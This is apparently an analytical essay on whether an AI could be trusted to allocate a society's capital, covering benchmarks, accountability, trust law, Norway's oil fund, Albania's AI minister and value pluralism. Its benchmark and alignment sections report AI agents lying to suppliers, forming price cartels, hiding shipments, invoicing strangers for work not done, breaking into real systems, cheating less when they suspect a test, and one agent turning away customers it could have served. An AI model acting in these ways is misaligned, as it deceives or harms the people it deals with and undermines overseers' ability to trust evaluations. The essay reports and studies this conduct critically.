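In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The model is told in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a separate arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compares five models'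 earnings and behavior.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

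Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices. In another run, its supplier refused it a discount, and it told a new supplier that it was already paying the discounted price, which the new supplier then matched. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments.

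Cartels were common in the arena too. In a game described by TechCrunch and quoted by Reece (2026), three models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in these tests, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In other simulations covered in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

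None of this broke the models' instructions, which were to maximise one number. Lying to a supplier raises that number, just as moving the survey to June raises reported welfare. The consequences would be worse for an allocator, because it would be acting for the supplier, the customer and the rival, and a dollar gained by deceiving one of them would add nothing to the population's wealth.

GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, which shows that honest profit is possible. Misconduct and higher earnings do sometimes go together, though. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. A later model from an honest model's developer may not be honest either. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

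It is also unclear how seriously the models take these games, and a model that deceives in a game may be honest in real work. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, suspected throughout its simulated year that it was being tested, and recalled details of the benchmark from the published paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It came 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

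### Real customers and live markets

Experiments with real money remove some of that doubt. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had spent nearly $3,200, most of it on running the models. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it invoiced strangers instead, billing them over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The researchers cancelled all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them, and Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

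Newer models behaved better under tighter rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
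|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it attempted so little. It spent little on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including some it could have served in time. Fable 5.2 made most of the sales, mainly permit reports for builders and funeral programmes. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

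Three days is a short time to build a business, and many human founders would also have lost money. Still, the ranking has the same fault as the welfare survey. It rewards the smallest loss, so the model that served nobody came first. An agent managing a population's savings might likewise leave them in the bank if it were judged by its yearly losses.

Trading is closer to the investing half of an allocator's work. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which the American AI lab Nof1 lets several models trade real money in live markets without human intervention and publishes their gains and losses. In the first season, in autumn 2025, six models each began with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5 percent. The other four lost between 31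 and 63 percent, with GPT-5 last. The contest later moved to American shares.

Each model had only one account for a few weeks, which is weak evidence of skill, and those models are now well out of date. The size of the losses is more informative, because the models chose how much to risk. An investor who loses 63 percent needs 2.7-fold growth to recover, which is what an extra 2 percentage points of annual growth would provide over 50 years.

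### The state of alignment in late 2026

AI companies' safety assessments report more serious behaviour than bad trades and fake invoices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

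Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. An allocator with a growth target could fail in the same way without being treacherous. It could notice signs that a dam was about to flood an inhabited valley and find a reason to carry on building.

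OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The tests caught the problem and the company gave up a release because of it, which is encouraging. But the model with these problems was the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which never lied on Vending-Bench. An allocator that served for 50 years would go through many new versions, and each could fail in the same way.

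METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In its October review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Supporters of an allocator want an agent more capable than any person or institution, so METR's main reason for thinking the risk low would not apply to it.

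Tests are also becoming harder to trust. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, so it may be more honest as well as better at spotting tests.

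Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimated how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. People deciding whether to appoint an allocator would especially need that estimate, because they could observe the allocator only in tests until they gave it the money.

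Optimists can reply that training sometimes improves behaviour well beyond the cases it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents about the values in Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, which is another example of Goodhart's law, though the researchers also found ways around this problem.

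Jack Lindsey was less hopeful, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two views are compatible, since one method can work in a study even if most methods work poorly. But an allocator's training would have to carry over to a situation that no developer can rehearse, in which it actually controls everyone's capital and has good evidence that nobody is testing it.

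## Who could question, correct or dismiss the agent

If an allocator departed from its mandate, somebody would have to notice, get an explanation and stop it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

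In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this arrangement from accountability as a virtue. An official who is open, fair and ready to listen has the virtue even if nobody can dismiss them. People who expect the agent to be benevolent are mostly counting on the virtue, but they would need the arrangement in case they had misjudged the agent's character.

### Judges who know less than the agent

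An allocator could give reasons for every decision, at any length and in any language, but the forum would still have to judge whether those reasons were good.

People can easily check some reasons that they could never have found themselves. In the earlier example with pumps and heaters, the allocator says that no plan is worth more than 180. A sceptic can confirm this with simple algebra. A plan for x pumps and y heaters is worth 3x + 2y, which equals (2x + y) + (x + y). The first bracket is the steel used, which can't exceed 100 tonnes, and the second is the labour used, which can't exceed 80 weeks. Similar proofs exist for plans of this type with millions of products, and a simple program can check them. But the proof depends on the assumption that a pump is worth 3 and a heater 2. A court that wanted to know whether the villagers really needed pumps would have to weigh the allocator's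 evidence, and the allocator would be far better at assembling evidence than the court would be at judging it.

In cases like that, a forum's objections are right less often as the agent improves. Suppose a review panel objects to 80 percent of the allocator's bad decisions and, mistakenly, to 20 percent of its good ones. If 5 percent of decisions are bad, then out of 1,000 the panel objects to 40 bad ones and 190 good ones, so about 17 percent of its objections are right. If the allocator improves until only 1 percent of decisions are bad, that share drops to about 4 percent. The panel is as accurate as before, but its members now have good reason to doubt themselves and may start approving everything. That would be a mistake where the stakes are high. Even at 4 percent, acting on every objection prevents more harm than it causes if letting a bad decision through does more than about 25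 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

This calculation assumes honest errors. A treacherous agent would choose bad decisions of the kind that the panel tends to miss.

The panel could use its own AI to audit the allocator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human review of AI decisions, if it happens at all, may depend on more AI. An independent auditor would be more useful than a copy of the allocator, which would share its blind spots. Where the auditor and the allocator disagreed, people would know which decisions to check, though they would then have to decide which AI to believe.

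The agent's ability also weakens the threat of dismissal. If the agent produces 100 per person and the best replacement would produce 60, people are better off keeping it until it wastes or misdirects more than 40. If its output rises to 1,000 and the replacement's stays at 60, it can waste or misdirect up to 940 before people would gain by dismissing it. The threat would be more credible if a second system of similar ability were ready to take over.

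The forum's members would also depend on the allocator for their income. Governments already pay the judges who rule on their actions, and some constitutions forbid governments to cut those judges' salaries. A mandate could include a similar rule, but it would also have to cover journalists, lawyers and auditors, since the allocator would distribute their income too.

### What the law requires of a trustee

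Courts have centuries of experience with people who manage other people's money and know more about it than the owners do. A trustee, for example, holds property for beneficiaries, who are often children. English law and the legal systems derived from it impose strict duties on trustees.

A trustee's strictest duty is loyalty. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hand it over to the child, although it had not found any fraud. The judge reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, few would be renewed for beneficiaries. This rule suits a court that can't read motives, because the court only has to establish who ended up with the lease.

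A mandate could also forbid the allocator to spend anything on itself. But the chips and power plants it runs on might be among the best investments for everyone, so a ban could be very expensive. If the mandate allowed exceptions, people would again have to judge whether the allocator meant each purchase to benefit the public or itself.

Trustees must also use reasonable care and skill, and more if they have special expertise. Courts judge this largely by procedure, such as whether the trustee spread the risks and took advice, and by what other competent trustees would have done. Courts could check an allocator's procedure but would have no other allocators to compare it with.

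The duty to keep accounts would be the easiest to impose, since software can record every payment and the data behind it. But that duty does not include giving reasons. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), the English Court of Appeal let trustees withhold their reasons for choosing how much each family member received. Withholding reasons may prevent quarrels in a family, but citizens would have good cause to want them from an agent that set everybody's income.

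A trustee who breaks these duties must make good the loss with their own money. This remedy wouldn't work against an allocator, because any damages would come from the capital it already held for the people it had harmed. Its developers or the officials in charge of it would have to pay instead. Perhaps they should anyway, since an AI can't legally own property today, and a company or public body would have to be the trustee and use the AI as its manager.

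A court can remove a trustee for the beneficiaries' welfare, without proof of dishonesty. Under a rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the trust property can also end the trust and take the property. A whole population could never use this rule, because its beneficiaries include children and probably people not yet born. The agent's mandate would need a substitute, such as a majority vote. Either way, removal would work only if banks and land registries carried it out, and they might not if the agent also ran them.

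### Norway's oil fund

Norway already has people doing the investing half of this job. Its Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad and was worth 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025. Parliament endorses the main choices, such as holding 70 percent in shares. The Ministry of Finance writes the mandate and sets a benchmark index of thousands of shares and bonds. Norges Bank, the central bank, picks the investments independently of politicians. Under the government's spending rule, withdrawals should follow the fund's expected real return over time, which the government estimates at 3 percent a year, or about 640 billion kroner at that value. In normal years the government should spend well below this, to leave room for higher spending in bad ones.

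The benchmark index helps parliament judge a manager who knows more about shares than it does. In 2025 Norges Bank earned 15.1 percent, 0.28 percentage points less than the benchmark. Over 20 years it has beaten the benchmark by an average of 0.12 points a year. If the yearly gap had a standard deviation of half a point, luck alone could easily produce that average, and it would take about 70 years of similar results to make luck an unlikely explanation by the usual statistical standard.

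Norway can tolerate that doubt because Norges Bank has little discretion. About 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the index the ministry chose. An allocator would have discretion over nearly everything, and there would be no outside market to provide an index for judging its results.

Parliament has also had to decide what the fund may own. A Council on Ethics, set up in 2004, used to recommend which companies to exclude. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar after the council objected to the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the sale would set a precedent for selling technology shares worth as much as $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). In a speech quoted by European Pensions, Stoltenberg told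 parliament that seven companies made up 16 percent of the fund's shareholdings.

Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports that parliament voted 85 to 17 on 4 November 2025 to have the rules rewritten. The Labour government relied on conservative votes against its usual allies. In the meantime, the council can only warn Norges Bank about companies, and Norges Bank cannot exclude any under the ethical rules. The council's new risk assessments also remain unpublished, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. Parliament therefore corrected the mandate in a public vote, but the change reduced the information available to the public.

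A government commission proposed permanent rules on 15 October 2026. The council would still assess companies, but Norges Bank would choose the response and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The reasons for exclusions would remain public. The fund could again invest in nuclear weapons makers based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, as NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains. A Green politician called this "completely crazy", and only the right-wing Progress Party was positive, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Amnesty International warned that the changes could be the worst setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years. The government will consult the public before making its own proposal.

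Norwegians disagree about whether the pause was wise, but they know which politicians voted for it and can vote against them. The weak point is that parliament depends on the fund, which pays for about 27 percent of the 2026 central government budget. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether Norway can still afford its ethical principles. A parliament that got all of its revenue from an allocator would find it even harder to forbid a profitable investment. People in Gaza had no vote on any of this, because the fund answers only to Norwegians.

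### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister in charge of public procurement. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website.

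There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tenders. It helps people apply for documents online, which removes one opportunity for bribery, and it was supposed to start summarising bids soon, according to a New York Times report reposted by Alfapress. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told the German broadcaster DW that nobody outside knows whether it can decide anything independently. Without known decisions to question, the public can learn little from Diella about how well an AI would award contracts.

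The presidential decree that accompanied Diella's appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built Diella with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama. In December 2025 prosecutors put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders, according to Anliker, writing for the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. The prosecutors allege that the suspects used threats and violence to make competing firms drop complaints, Tirana Times reports. In August 2026 the police arrested a businessman accused in the same case. The charges concern the agency's own contracts, not decisions by Diella. But using an AI that can't take bribes gives little protection if its owners can be bribed, since they control which data and bids it receives.

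When Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, had a complaint about Diella, she had to sue people and institutions. She asked a court to stop the government from using her face and voice and sought €1 million in damages. The defendants are the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama, according to DW.

Rama's promises have since become more modest. On 17 November 2026 the government launched a new model of centralised purchasing. Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), published by the public broadcaster, still names "Minister Diella" as the presenter in its headline. Rama said work on the electronic system was only about to begin. According to the government's Media and Information Agency, Diella would supervise steps such as writing specifications and comparing bids, and humans would still make the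 decisions. Rama also said purchases without competition had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. If so, Albania made that progress before any AI was ready to evaluate tenders.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An automated system did far more harm in the Netherlands, although it had no power to take anyone's money. The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked their claims later. If parents couldn't document some of their own share of the cost, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a €500 payment might owe the full €10,000. Officials wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. Families lost their savings and homes, and some parents lost their jobs or marriages.

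From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The officials were the human check on the model, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they got no information about why an application had scored highly.

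The software alone would have led only to some unfair inspections. Most of the damage came afterwards, from a harsh reading of the law, officials who assumed fraud, and courts that upheld the demands. The forums that should have protected the parents all existed, but they failed to do so. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 over its treatment of more than 200 families. That year, one of the authority's own lawyers advised that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019.

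Correction came mainly from sustained outside pressure. Parents and a lawyer representing them kept fighting, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws obtained documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers and officials but also parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. Two months later, voters again made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest. The state promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and eventually recognised well over 30,000 of them. Many waited years for a full settlement.

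A supporter of the allocator can point out that in this case people wrote the rule, ignored the warnings and took many years to stop. A better AI might have noticed within weeks that thousands of supposed fraudsters had only lost receipts. A critic can reply that the people who ended the practice were hard to silence because they had other employers, their own lawyers or seats in parliament. An allocator that controlled everyone's income would weaken that independence, even unintentionally.

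### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

All of these difficulties would be smaller if the allocator were reliably right, but the philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right is not enough to justify power over others. He grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but replies to them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows exactly which operation a patient needs may not force it on the patient. Estlund thinks that power over others needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and a reasonable person could suspect any group of experts of bias.

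Estlund thinks competence matters, because if a fair procedure were enough, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin. He argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance, in a way that reasonable people can accept. The objection to an allocator would therefore be much weaker if the evidence for its good character were so strong that no reasonable person could doubt it. Current methods for testing AI don't provide evidence nearly that strong.

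A population could also vote to appoint the allocator. Its authority would then come from the vote, which would answer Estlund's question, at least for the people who voted. Its authority over their grandchildren would need a new justification.

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) examines government in which algorithms structure and constrain decisions, which Danaher calls "algocracy". He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the grounds for them, so he worries more about opacity than about the secret collection of data. Resisting such systems means giving up their benefits. Having humans review the decisions, or using technology to help people understand more, may not work once the systems are complex enough. If Danaher is right, an initial vote to approve an allocator wouldn't solve the problem, because voters would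 be consenting to later decisions whose grounds they could never follow.

This seems too demanding as a general rule. Few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates, and most don't think the bank is illegitimate for that reason. But economists outside the bank do understand and can object in public, where voters can hear them. There might be nobody who understands an allocator's decisions well enough to do the same.

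Discussing the current proposals for handover, Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean if a godlike AI directed society, or where most of humanity would get to agree to this. Teslo also doubts that anybody could establish that the AI was benevolent, and recalls someone at a large AI company who spoke of the outcome with resignation, as if it were already settled. The objection about consent applies even if everyone ends up comfortable, because people may still want to decide where their society is going. Supporters can correctly answer that nobody consented to today's distribution of capital either, but voters can change tax and property law at the next election, whereas several of the proposed handovers include no way to reverse them.

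### States that don't need their citizens

Teslo also argues, in Parekh's summary, that work gives people leverage as well as income, because they can quit, bargain or strike. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states. Voting is only the visible part of what keeps governments responsive. Governments have also needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, which gave them reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot. If AI supplies the revenue, soldiers and officials, governments may keep holding elections but have less reason to respect the results, even if nobody plots a takeover.

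An allocator would, almost by definition, hand out income without needing anything from those who receive it, so nobody could put pressure on it by refusing to work or pay.

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and people who pay little tax take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, overstates the case by asserting that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which it lists as rentier states, live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have given most of their citizens subsidies, public services and often government jobs, but their citizens lack the power to replace their rulers. That makes the comparison more relevant to an allocator, whose supporters promise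 people a good income but can offer them much less control.

Norway, the obvious counterexample, has both huge oil revenues and a healthy democracy. But it had parties, courts and a free press long before it had oil, and it still raises most of its budget in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues could accept Norway as evidence that strong institutions survive partial independence from taxpayers, but no country has tried being completely independent of them.

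Another reply is that societies have gone on supporting people who don't work. Germany has paid state pensions since 1891, under an emperor, a dictatorship and several republics. This is good evidence that large transfers can outlast the government that created them. However, pensions have powerful defenders, because pensioners vote and today's workers expect to become pensioners. The record is worse for people without such defenders. The Nazi dictatorship stopped the pensions of the Jews it deported while it went on paying other pensioners.

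### Votes, audits and expiry dates

Supporters can also build accountability into the mandate, which could require regular votes on whether to keep the agent, outside audits, and an expiry date after which its powers lapse unless people renew them. One advantage of an expiry date over a right of dismissal is that the agent would lose its powers, rather than keep them, if citizens were too unsure or divided to agree.

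Frequent reviews can make up for mediocre reviewers. Suppose a fault in the mandate wastes 2 percent of the capital each year, and each review has an even chance of finding it. Finding it will take two reviews on average. If reviews come every five years, the fault lasts about ten years and costs 18 percent of the capital, but if they come every 20 years, it lasts about 40 years and costs 55 percent. (Norway's expert council recommended five-year reviews of the oil fund's strategy in January 2026.) More reviews help only if a later one might catch what an earlier one missed. Reviewers who relied on the allocator for their data could make the same mistake every time.

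An allocator that wanted to stay in office could pay out a large dividend the week before a vote, much as it could to improve the results of a welfare survey. The mandate could fix the dates of payments and have someone else count the votes. It could also set aside money for the allocator's critics in a fund the allocator didn't control.

Frequent reviews would also make long-term investment harder, since an agent facing a vote every five years has less reason to start a railway that takes fifteen. Norway handles this by keeping broad political support for the strategy while reviewing the manager. Similarly, a population could commit to particular projects for long periods while appointing the agent that chooses them for short terms.

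People would have to enforce these provisions themselves. When the mandate expired, they would need working access to the accounts, the power supply and the registers of ownership, and some of them would need to know how to run an economy that the allocator had run for years. To be able to enforce an expiry date, a country would have to keep training such people throughout the mandate, and the expense would look like pure waste as long as the allocator did well.

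## Whether one agent can respect many values

Even an allocator that people could dismiss would have to choose between ways of life while it served. Suppose it could build a 200-megawatt dam that would lower electricity bills across a province but flood a valley that a local community holds sacred. The decision can be hard for three reasons that are easy to confuse.

People want different things. Alice wants cheap electricity, and Bob wants to keep fishing in the valley. If both can rank the options and show how strongly they feel, an allocator can add up their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests, but somebody has to decide how much weight each person's utility gets.

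People also disagree about how to live, and the political philosopher John Rawls argued that free people will go on doing so even if they all reason carefully, partly because their experiences differ. Alice may think a valley matters only for what people do there, while Bob believes he owes it to his ancestors to protect it. An allocator could still treat Bob's belief as a strong preference and add it to the sum. Bob might reply that a duty isn't a preference, and that nobody has the right to weigh it against electricity bills. That is a serious objection to the allocator's authority, but it doesn't show that a single objective is impossible.

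The idea of a single objective faces a serious problem only if some values have no common scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought this was sometimes true of basic human values. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who studies hard choices, wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that there is "no meterstick of human values", and that even government policies often can't be ranked as better, worse or equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that the case for toleration need not depend on whether values are plural, so a country can tolerate many ways of life without accepting Berlin's or Chang's view.

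### A valley without a number

Carla cares about both the electricity and the valley. She would build the dam if it generated more than 300 megawatts and keep the valley if it generated less than 100. In between, she doesn't think either option is better.

If Carla found the dam and the valley equally good at 200 megawatts, a dam that generated 201 megawatts at the same cost would have to be better than the valley. But she says that one more megawatt wouldn't make it better. So for her, neither option is better and they aren't equal, which is what philosophers usually mean by incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of this "small improvement argument" back to the 1950s.

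No utility function can represent Carla's view, because it would have to give the valley one exact value. The allocator should build the dam if the valley is worth as much as 150 megawatts, but not if it is worth as much as 250. Both figures fit every firm judgement Carla has made, so asking her more questions wouldn't help. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, finds the same problem in health policy, where officials often score treatments by years of life adjusted for quality. In one example, a treatment that adds ten years of life and slightly improves eight other years scores 11.6, while one that adds eight years and greatly improves eight other years scores 12. A different set of exact scores could agree on all the clear cases but reverse this ranking, and Herlitz argues that choosing between such sets is arbitrary.

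Some comparison is possible without an exact scale. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, criticises the philosopher John Gray for confusing the lack of an exact scale with the lack of any comparison. Carla has no doubts about a dam of 50 megawatts or one of 500, so an allocator could still rule out many bad plans on her behalf.

Some philosophers think that Carla doesn't know which option is better. This view would be the most favorable for an allocator, since a better reasoner might find the exact figure. Others think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, and that no exact figure exists. Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. An allocator would face much the same problem on either of these last two views, because no fact would determine what it should do between 100 and 300 megawatts.

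Monists reject this whole picture because they think there is only one basic value, such as well-being, and that everything else matters as a means to it. Pluralists reply that a person who rightly chooses the dam can still regret losing the valley, which would be strange if they had just chosen more of the same value. The argument is suggestive, but a monist can answer that some people lose the valley while others gain the electricity.

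Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise a hard choice. If they add up their objectives with fixed weights, one option always scores higher than the other or exactly the same. They can instead list every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but this doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on the list, because the cake is better in one respect. Wang accepts that the argument doesn't apply directly to language models, which can at least describe a choice as hard.

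Wang also describes a more modest use of computers, in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients more equal access, but the organs spend longer in transit. The researchers used the simulation to eliminate rules that did worse on some measures and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

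### Private choices and unanimous wishes

A mandate could be impossible to fulfil even if everyone had a complete ranking of the possible outcomes. Most people would want an allocator to respect each person's private life and never pass up a change that everyone prefers. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that no rule can always do both.

Sen counts how people sleep and the colour of their walls as private matters, even if a majority would like the walls white. A plain sum of utilities gives such choices little protection. If Alice gains 10 from pink walls and each of 1,000 neighbours would gain 0.02 from white ones, white walls give the higher total, 20 to 10.

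The best-known version of the paradox concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people called Prude and Lewd.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it. Suppose each may choose between reading the book and having nobody read it. As Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) explains, Lewd would choose to read it, and Prude would choose to have nobody read it. A planner who respects both choices therefore gives the book to Lewd. But both of them would rather that Prude read it. Adding that unanimous preference produces a cycle, as Econlib shows, in which Prude reading beats Lewd reading, which beats nobody reading, which beats Prude reading.

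An allocator would therefore break its mandate whatever it did with the book. It could offer to broker a deal in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Both would gain, but somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading, which would intrude on the private life the allocator was supposed to protect. Rich people could also use such deals to pay poor people to live as the rich preferred.

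The mandate could instead require the allocator to ignore people's wishes about other people's private lives. The allocator would then sometimes refuse a change that everyone wanted, which may be acceptable. It would also need to know which matters count as private. If a city dweller who will never visit the valley wants it to survive, the allocator could regard this as meddling or as a legitimate concern for something sacred, and the people who want the dam would disagree with the people who want the valley about which it is.

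*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends the problem to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with them. It argues that this kind of freedom can also conflict with unanimous preferences, and that we can't easily avoid the conflict by assuming people don't have the preferences that cause it. Pettit's account matters here because if an allocator had such power over people, they would be unfree even if it never misused that power.

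### The case against optimising humanity's preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against building a single AI that estimates everyone's preferences and optimises the total. An allocator with a social welfare function would do much the same with capital.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with incomparability. One of their examples is a person who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security without political freedom. The proposals for an allocator could put whole populations in a similar position, by offering them a secure income in return for much of their control over the economy. If people can't rank those two lives, a sum of their utilities can't justify the exchange. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. They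 accept that some comparisons between people are easy, as when one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask.

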